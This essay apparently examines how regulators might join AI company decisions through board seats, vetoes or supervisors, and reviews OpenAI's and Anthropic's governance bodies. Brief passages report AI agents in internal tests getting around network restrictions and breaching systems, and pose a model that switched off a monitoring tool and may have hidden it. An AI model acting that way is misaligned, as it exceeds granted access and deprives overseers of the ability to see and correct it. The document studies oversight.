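# Regulator board seats and vetoes in AI companies

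## How an AI company makes decisions and where a regulator could enter

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They largely decide for themselves what to train, how to use it and when to sell it. Some people want a public authority to take part in those decisions from inside the company, through a board seat, a right to veto certain decisions, or officials who work on site and can give orders. A 2026 United States Senate bill would put public representatives on AI companies' boards. Governments have held similar powers over banks, railways, defence contractors and privatised industries. How much any of these powers could change at an AI developer depends on which decisions it covers and who makes them now.

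### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own the company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the senior executives, who run the business, and can dismiss them.

The details depend on the law where a company is registered, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, normally with one vote per share. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* gives the board the power to manage the company or direct its management, and lets the holders of a majority of shares remove a director, in most companies without giving a reason. Shareholders do not run the business themselves, and a textbook on Open Casebook describes even their rights of oversight as "attenuated". Google DeepMind's case is more complicated because it belongs to Alphabet, whose directors are also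 responsible for Google's search and advertising.

A board acts by majority vote of the directors present, if there are enough for a quorum. Under the default rules, a nine-member board needs five directors for a quorum, and three of those five can carry a decision. A lone director can ask questions, argue and dissent but still lose every vote. A company can change the default in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others and to let one class of shares elect its own directors, whom only the holders of that class can remove without cause. A law creating a government director, meaning a board member whom a public authority chooses, could use much of this existing framework.

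Every director has a legal duty of care and loyalty, called a fiduciary duty, to the company and its shareholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that care means getting the important facts before deciding and reading management's papers critically. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's best interests and keeping one's own interests out of it. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, judges don't second-guess a decision because it turned out badly if directors without a conflict of interest made it carefully and in good faith, and courts step in over carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence. They enforce loyalty more strictly. A company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and a loyal director may not have the company break the law to increase its profits.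 Ordinary regulation therefore already constrains board decisions, even without a government representative on the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, including a public benefit named in the charter.

### The decisions at stake

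A release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out in their study of who controls advanced AI. Many of the earlier ones look small at the time, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor. The decisions that a regulator would most want to reach are these:

- Starting a large training run. Executives and research leaders choose the design and the date. The board tends to see the run as a line in a budget or a plan to buy computing power.
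- Using a model inside the company, for instance to write code or to help train its successor. Research and engineering managers usually settle this, and no customer sees it.
- Releasing a model. The chief executive and a few senior colleagues normally decide.
- Spending on security and safety. The board approves the overall budget and executives divide it up.
- Dismissing staff. The board hires and fires the top executives. Managers deal with everyone else, including the safety researchers who might object to a release.
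- Restructuring or selling the company. This goes to the board, and the biggest changes go to the shareholders as well.

Delaware law requires the board to consider only the biggest of these decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a company that wants to sell substantially all of its assets needs the approval of its board and of a majority of its voting stock, and a dissolution normally needs the same approvals. A training run or a release is ordinary business, which reaches the directors if the company's own rules require it or if the chief executive thinks they should hear about it.

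A company's rules may require board approval for a model only in narrow cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks when it develops and releases models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes a special case in which the policy calls for approval by the directors and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board. This approval is needed when Anthropic's reasons for going ahead rest partly on marginal risk, roughly the argument that its model adds little to the danger already posed by other developers' models. At a company with rules like these, a government director with full voting rights could go a year without voting on a model.

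The decision to use an AI system internally is probably the least likely to come before a board, even though it is more dangerous than many others. Anthropic warns in the same policy that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

### Regulating the model or the company

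A government can regulate a risky industry's products, as drug regulators do when they approve individual medicines, or its firms, as bank regulators do when they examine a whole bank. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. A failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, while a pill seldom becomes riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. They propose entity-based regulation, in which a law would apply to a company that meets some criterion, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and would cover all of that company's risky activities.

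Part of their case is that lawmakers' measures of danger can quickly go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant as a rough marker of danger. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold, which was therefore out of date before any law containing it could take effect.

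Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that bear more directly on boards and vetoes. Some have nothing to do with a model's properties. A foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret and build its own powerful models, a poorly vetted employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or executives could quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Other dangers come from combining models. A company might have one model that acts skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological data, and a weaker model that has the data. Testing each model separately would miss what the two could do together.

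Proponents of a spending threshold have a fairly good answer to the objection that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under it. Courts and bank regulators have long experience looking through such arrangements, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, the split would be hard to hide. Proponents concede that they have a weaker answer if dangerous capabilities spread to developers below the threshold.

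The paper also leaves open how strict the law should be with the companies it covers. It lists possible requirements ranging from public disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, to inspection as constant as that of a nuclear power plant, but endorses none in particular. None of these requirements puts an official on the board. The paper gives a good reason to look inside AI companies and a workable test for choosing which ones, but the choice between a director, a veto and an inspector has to rest on other grounds.

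### Four points of entry

Proposals for public control often fail to distinguish four powers. A right to information lets its holder see what the company is doing. A vote gives its holder a say in a collective decision, but the majority can override it. A power to stop lets its holder block a decision but not replace it with another. A power to command goes furthest, because its holder can order the company to do something it would rather not do, such as hire more security staff or withdraw a product.

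A board seat gives a director information and a vote. Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company refuses, it has to prove in court that the purpose is improper. Shareholders, by contrast, must state a proper purpose under oath, and a court will usually order the company to hand over only formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The right to examine records helps only a director who knows what to look for, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what executives tell them. Directors also have a fiduciary duty, so even one chosen by the government owes loyalty to the company.

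A veto lets its holder stop a decision that others have made, but not make a different one. Governments have often held vetoes through golden shares. A golden share, which can be a single share, lets its holder block specified decisions regardless of how much of the company it represents. The veto covers only those decisions, so a veto over the sale of the company can't stop a training run. Unless the drafters add a right to information, the holder learns only what the company must report.

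A supervisor is a public official who examines a company continuously and can order it to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how bank supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator is an outside expert who examines an AI developer and reports but cannot give orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something between the two, a resident team that the companies would finance through a shared fund. The team could halt training runs above a set amount of computing, releases above a set level of capability, and the running of autonomous AI agents outside a sealed test environment. They call this team a supervisor, but it could not order a company to spend more on security, so its power is closer to an on-site veto. Its first trigger, the amount of computing, has the same measurement problem that defeated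 the threshold in SB 1047.

In a release review, the government or its delegate examines a model before the developer makes it available. The reviewer sees one model at one moment, and can block its release if the law requires it to pass the review first. Of the four, this is the closest to drug regulation. The review doesn't cover what the developer does with the model in-house before asking for approval.

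| Point of entry | Information | Vote | Stop | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on the board | Company records and board papers | Yes, usually one among many | Only with extra votes, or when the other directors split evenly | No |
| Veto | Notice of the listed decisions | No | Yes, for the listed decisions | No |
| Supervisor on site | Continuous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release review | One model, before release | No | Yes, if release needs approval | Only as conditions on the release |

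Drafters can combine these. A director whose consent the company needs before a large training run holds a seat and a veto at once.

### The case for entry and the case against

One case for letting a regulator in rests on incentives and democratic control. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that the market will push developers to spend too little on safety, that part of the harm will fall on outsiders and could exceed what a developer can pay, and that democratic governments should have a say in a technology likely to change society so much. Anthropic's conduct gives the first claim some support. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities ran far ahead of safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety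 restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic now writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's argument for safety is good enough. Another reason is secrecy, because serious incidents can happen inside a company without any product release to prompt a review. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in internal training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

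One argument against giving regulators board seats or vetoes is that officials could misuse them. An official who can stop a release can also trade consent for favours, or press a company to make its models' output more favourable to the party in office, and the next government inherits whatever powers this one sets up. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the risk of authoritarian capture, the limits of the bureaucracy and America's lead over its adversaries among the questions on which they are unsure and may disagree with each other. Regulators would also slow decisions, since every consent takes time and Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If OpenAI's own engineers needed about two months to understand what they were seeing, an official reading board papers would hardly have been quicker. Involving a regulator can also make it less clear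 who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind every consequential decision, because responsibility tends to get lost in committees. A government director adds another member to the committee, and if that director voted for a release that went wrong, the government would be investigating a decision it had helped make.

These arguments apply more to some of the four powers than to others. Anthropic's complaint is about a race between companies. A rule that binds every developer might end that race, but one director on one board cannot. The fear of political control applies most to a supervisor, who can give orders, and to a veto used without published reasons. It applies least to a single vote among nine, which is also the power least likely to change anything. Blurred responsibility is mainly a problem for the board seat, because a director shares in the board's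 decision. A supervisor or reviewer does not, so any mistake they make is separate from the board's.

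## What a public-interest requirement would ask of a company

An official who can vote on an AI company's decisions or block them needs a standard for judging them. Without one, the company can't know in advance what it has to do, and nobody can show afterwards that the official misused the power. A public-interest requirement could provide that standard by giving the company a legal duty to weigh or serve the public's interests in its decisions, beyond those of its shareholders. American law already places duties of roughly this kind on broadcasters, public benefit corporations and banks, and the Senate bill of 2026 would add one for AI companies.

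### The public interest in broadcasting

Under the Communications Act of 1934, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses a station if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress did not define the phrase. In *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the phrase was too vague to be lawful.

The dispute was about contracts that barred local stations from carrying a rival network's programmes. In 1939 the Mutual network had exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to stations in towns served only by NBC or CBS affiliates. NBC and CBS enforced their contracts, so thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC decided that such contracts were against the public interest and said it would refuse licences to stations that signed them. The networks argued that Congress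 had, in effect, given the FCC the power to make law.

The Court upheld the rules, holding that the phrase took its meaning from the purpose of the Act and the nature of radio. There were too few frequencies for everyone, so someone had to choose among applicants, and the interest at stake was that of listeners in the "larger and more effective use of radio". A detailed list of abuses would have left the FCC too little flexibility in an industry that was changing fast. The judges declined to consider whether the rules were wise and checked only that the FCC had evidence for its findings and had stayed within its powers. Justice Murphy, dissenting, thought that Congress had authorised the FCC to choose between applicants for a frequency, and that the majority was letting it reorganise a whole industry on the basis of a general phrase.

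Much of the Court's reasoning depended on scarcity, but the number of AI models has no natural limit. A bare "public interest" test in an AI law would therefore have less context to narrow it. Judges today would also defer less to an agency on the phrase's meaning. Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, notes that the Supreme Court has ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

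A dispute in 2026 shows how far an official can try to stretch the phrase "public interest". In April the FCC began reviewing the licences of eight ABC stations long before they expired. It cited the company's diversity practices, but the review came amid a quarrel over a joke by the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel that had offended President Trump. ABC called the review retaliation. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that broadcasters get free use of the airwaves and owe the public something in exchange (Noveck, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, 2026). Carr also applied the public-interest standard to the choice of which speeches to broadcast, saying that ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect the renewal of its licences (Reason, *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect*, 2026). ABC has asked a federal judge to stop the review, and its lawyer argued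 that the company was waiting with its "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*). In its 1943 opinion, the Court warned that it would have faced a "wholly different" case if the FCC had chosen among applicants by their political views.

### Delaware's balancing duty

The directors of a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic must weigh shareholders' returns, the public benefit in the charter, and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The Delaware Code does not rank the three. Nearly any informed decision satisfies this duty if the director has no conflict of interest, because it fails only when "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director whose shares would gain value from a release can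 still vote for it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a listed company worth $500 billion, 2% would be worth $10 billion, so the $2 million alternative allows many more investors to sue. A regulator or a person harmed by a model could not sue over the balance without owning enough shares. The company must give shareholders a statement on its progress at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. In practice, the duty probably does more to protect directors who choose to give up profit than to make any director do so.

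### Safety and soundness in banking

Bank regulators can take action against an "unsafe or unsound practice", another phrase Congress left undefined. Some courts have relied on a description John Horne, then a federal regulator of savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. He described conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could, if it continued, expose the institution, its shareholders or the deposit insurance funds to abnormal risk, loss or damage.

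In September 2026 two federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted a narrower definition (Federal Register, 2026). A bank's practice must still depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances already or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The regulators refused to put a percentage on "likely", but the harm or risk must be more than "speculative or merely possible". Damage to a bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects the bank's financial condition. Poor computer security can count if a breach would probably be expensive enough to meet this test.

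This standard is more precise than the other two, but it would transfer badly to AI. It protects the bank and its insurer, whereas the worst harms from an AI model would mostly fall on outsiders. It also relies on generally accepted standards of prudence, which bankers have had much longer to develop than AI developers have. The regulators did reserve the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, so a bank can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

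### The five goals of the Sanders bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a federal commission half the shares of the largest AI companies and representatives on their boards. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, according to the Act's summary, which does not rank these goals. The think tank American Action Forum notes in *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis of the bill, that the representatives would have to pursue the goals even at the expense of the company's finances. Shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so.

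Public safety and fair competition conflict when companies race each other. Suppose two developers have doubts about their new models, and each expects the other to release first. The commission would have a representative on each board, and the safest course might be for both companies to wait. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how companies compete, and an arranged delay looks very much like coordination. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since all the representatives would be pursuing the same goals. Enforcing it would remove what may be the best safety argument for having a representative on every board.

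### One ambiguous test result

Suppose an AI developer has finished a model that passed every safety test except one. In that test, the model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 runs. Some of the company's engineers blame a fault in the test, while others suspect the model was hiding what it did. Six more weeks of work would probably show which group is right. Waiting would cost $300 million in sales, and a rival would release a similar model first.

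Under the communications standard, an official could allow the release or block it. Under the 1943 Court's approach, either decision would stand if the official had evidence and a lawful reason, so the company could not predict the decision. A lot would depend on the purpose Congress wrote into the law. A purpose modelled on the radio law, such as "larger and more effective use" of AI, would favour release, while preventing catastrophes would favour waiting. The standard forbids the official to decide based on the company's politics, but it does not specify how much doubt about a model would justify blocking its release.

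Delaware's duty permits both choices too. Shareholders would have little hope of winning a suit against the board, whether they sued over the $300 million lost by waiting or over a release they thought reckless. The duty does forbid directors to decide in ignorance, for instance because nobody told them about the three runs. If the chief executive approves the release without consulting the board, as can easily happen, a court may have no board decision to examine.

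The new banking rule would almost certainly permit the release. An ambiguous result does not make serious financial harm to the company likely, and the test does not count harm to anyone else. Horne's older wording gives a supervisor more grounds to intervene, because it refers to possible consequences and abnormal risk. The 2026 rule also sets a lower threshold for warnings that a bank's board must act on. A supervisor can issue one if material harm "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions. A similar threshold for AI might let a supervisor order the company to improve how it investigates odd results, even if this model was released on schedule.

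A representative under the Sanders bill could defend either vote. Public safety favours waiting. Financial solvency favours selling, and the commission would have its own reason to care about money because its fund would have to pay out 5% of its value every year. That would be about $350 billion if the fund were worth $7 trillion, as the sponsor estimates. Fair competition might mean keeping up with the rival or refusing to let the race determine the decision. The other two goals give little guidance. But the bill doesn't require the representative to show that caution is profitable, which matters if the safe choice really is the more expensive one.

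### Narrow and broad standards

A narrow standard is enforceable because the company knows what it must do, an official can prove a breach, and a court can check the proof. But it catches only the harms its drafters had in mind. Critics of the banking rule told the regulators that supervisors who must wait until serious harm is likely will often act too late, and that the rule ignores dangers that are improbable but enormous. The ambiguous test could be such a case. Suppose there is a 2% chance that releasing the model now would cause $50 billion of damage that six more weeks of work would prevent. The expected damage is $1 billion, more than three times the cost of the delay, but a 2% chance would not meet a standard that requires harm to be likely.

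The regulators replied that a clear test directs effort to the most serious risks, and that the lower threshold for warnings leaves room to act early. They believe these standards would have let supervisors deal with the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. Hindsight makes that claim easy to believe, but it is hard to check. Their more useful point is that a supervisor has to show less harm as a bank's riskiness rises. An AI law could copy this by requiring less evidence against the companies with the most capable models.

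A broad standard covers harms that nobody has thought of yet, but a company that can justify any choice under it isn't bound by it. ABC's experience suggests that officials can also enforce such a standard selectively, against whichever company they want to bind. Defenders can answer that an agency can later make a broad phrase specific through rules. The FCC did this with the network contracts after hearing 96 witnesses over 73 days, but the process took more than three years, from the opening of its inquiry in March 1938 to the rules of May 1941. That is too slow for AI, as SB 1047's outdated computing threshold showed.

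A better answer to both objections is a list of duties, with published reasons for each decision. Congress gave the FCC such a list for deciding which communications services to subsidise for everyone. The FCC must consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether most households already buy it, and whether companies are deploying it, but it can update its decision as technology changes. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It also repeated that Congress must give an agency more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy, which is another reason to prefer a list for AI.

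For an AI developer, the list might require a written explanation of every anomalous safety result before release, an estimate of the harm if the worst explanation were true, and a plan for withdrawing the model. It could also specify whether lost sales or a rival's release date count as reasons to go ahead. In the example, the company could not release the model until it had explained the three runs or shown why release would be acceptable even if the model had been hiding something.

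Such a list would also determine who has to prove what, which often decides the case when the evidence is ambiguous. The FCC grants a licence only if it finds that the licence would serve the public, so doubt can count against the applicant. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has to show that harm is likely, so the bank benefits from doubt. Requiring an explanation before release would put the burden of proof on the AI developer, which knows the model best and can pay for more tests.

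Lists have weaknesses too. A company can write a polished explanation for a decision it has already made, and a duty to consider something doesn't require the company to act on it. Bank regulators refused to publish a list of prudent practices because they preferred to rely on examiners' judgment. Published reasons could also reveal security flaws or trade secrets, but an official can read the full explanation and publish a shorter one. Even a self-serving explanation gives outsiders a claim they can check against what the model later does.

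## The trusts and safety committees AI companies already have

A duty to the public achieves little unless somebody applies it. OpenAI has given that job to a nonprofit foundation with a safety committee, and Anthropic has given it to a trust. If these private bodies can already refuse a dangerous release, a government director or veto would add little. Their record is short, but it includes one attempt to remove a chief executive, which failed within five days.

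### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 its nonprofit board controlled a for-profit subsidiary with outside investors, who had no power to remove the directors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what happened next. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had not been at the meeting. He lost his post as chairman of the board and resigned from the company the same day. A day later, sources told reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and staff. On 20 November Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that the two would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both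 men and then resigned. By 22 November both had their jobs back. Of the four other directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The motive for the dismissal is disputed. It is often described as a fight over safety, but *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The episode is better evidence about the board's power. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could outvote it. It lost because the staff could work elsewhere and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A government director who voted to dismiss a popular chief executive would face the same threat. A safety rule that bound every large developer would be harder to defeat this way, since staff who left over a blocked release would face the same rule at any other large developer.

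### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Charity law gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in the plan. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After a year of review and negotiation, the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit kept control of it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company.

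The terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained similar terms. The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create other shares that vote on directors.

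On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. This is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing duty. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so they could not count lost sales as a reason to release the model with the ambiguous test result described earlier.

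The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has met the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same papers as the directors.

The attorneys general got less for themselves. California receives 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its rights, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review the plan. Senior people from the company meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its mission. None of these terms gives either state notice of a training run or a release, or the power to stop one.

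California still has some leverage over OpenAI. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent. That could matter when OpenAI sells shares to the public. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal to help the sale. The states have this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity, so they could not use it on Anthropic, which began as a for-profit company.

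### What OpenAI's safety committee has stopped

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Later testimony weakens that objection. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

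Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed its terms one by one and, citing this testimony, counted the power to halt releases among the terms OpenAI has honoured. But the public learned of the delays only because of a lawsuit, and still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The committee's influence over what happens before a release is more doubtful. Not For Private Gain lists several points at which OpenAI could have stopped the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company had patched it and resumed testing. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but by September it had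 not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own, and their right to approve safety decisions is of little use if the engineers who see a problem don't recognise it as one.

The committee also depends on people it is supposed to check. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the initial decision on whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the chief executive controlled who sat on that group, while the board relied on it for information. Kolter's access to board papers does not solve this problem, because executives decide what goes into them.

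Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. That month the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment met a deadline set by the attorneys general. The other directors still sit on both boards, so they supervise their own decisions. The Foundation must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the state's permission.

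### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

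In October 2026 Anthropic's trust had four trustees and an empty seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

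Separately, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

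A sale of the whole company, for example, needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The trust's four directors could block it in the board vote if they voted together, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

A model release might involve neither the trust nor the board. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board. Except in the special case where Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls for the trust's approval, trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive, and by then the model could already be on sale.

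Even the trust's board majority can disappear when a seat is vacant. loops's *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, notes that one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

The power to override the trust also appears to have changed hands with the listing. In May 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use to remove the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The prospectus does create a class of stock for employees other than the founders, with no economic rights and a vote only on limited matters. If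 Mowshowitz is right, investors are now less of a threat to the trust, and the managers it is meant to check are more of one.

There is no publicly known case of the trust refusing anything. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried still considered the arrangement untested in June 2026.

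| | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Its own directors | The Foundation's board | Its own trustees |
| Who can remove or override it | No shareholder | The Foundation's board | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus |
| What it sees | Most members also sit on the company's board | The chair gets the company's board papers | It advises the board and executives; its agreement was not public in early October 2026 |
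| What it can stop | A sale or a change of mission; it can replace every director | Any model release | Nothing directly; it can replace four of seven directors |
| What it has publicly stopped | Altman's employment, for five days | Two formal requests for delay, models unnamed | Nothing known |

### Pressure from investors and staff

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors protecting each company's mission harmed investors and achieved the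 opposite of what they wanted. At OpenAI, Altman stayed and the directors most worried about safety left.

They therefore prefer guardians whom investors can dismiss, because such guardians will know when to back off. That may well help the structure survive, but it also makes the guardians least likely to refuse when a refusal would cost investors the most, which is when the public may need it. All of these conclusions are tentative because there are only three companies to study.

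Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that such structures can restrain the profit motive. According to Caputo, Tallarita thinks a company will get rid of any internal safety body unless somebody with power rooted in its basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI's old board had that power on paper but still lost to the chief executive. Almost half of the company's safety researchers had left by October 2024. Caputo would protect safety teams the way American law protects the Federal Reserve, by limiting dismissals and providing funding that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

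Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. That would prevent a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. But if the law required nothing more, it would leave the members as short of staff and information as OpenAI's committee seems to be.

### The case for insiders, and for employees

The best defence of private bodies is that they can act quickly on inside knowledge. OpenAI's committee delayed models just by asking for more data. It did not have to hold a hearing or prove that harm was likely, as a bank supervisor must under the 2026 rule. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that people in the industry know "so much more, so much sooner" than regulators. By the time officials have understood a technology and written a rule for it, companies have operated freely for years. The Hugging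 Face incident counts against this defence, since OpenAI's own engineers were slow to understand it.

Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist, concludes that employees should share control. A company would have two chambers, one representing shareholders and the other workers. Together they would choose the top management, and each could veto the main strategic decisions. This goes further than Germany's system, in which workers at some large companies elect half of the supervisory board but a chair chosen by the shareholders has the casting vote. Ferreras considers whistleblower protection too weak a substitute, partly because companies can offer departing staff generous pay in return for silence.

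OpenAI's staff showed how they might use a veto in 2023, when they restored the chief executive by threatening to leave. Those who signed the threat rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast. Many employees at AI companies own shares, so they gain from a release much as investors do, and the public does not elect them. Ferreras's supporters could reply that the staff had three days and could only threaten to resign, whereas an elected chamber would have time and information before a decision. That is plausible, but time and information don't give employees a reason to put strangers' safety ahead of their own jobs.

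The proposal is stronger as a way to pass on information. An engineer who noticed odd traffic in May 2026 could have reported it to a body with the power to demand an answer from executives. A government director would need to hear about it from the same engineer, who might be slower to confide in an official.

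## Directors appointed by the government: votes, duties and information

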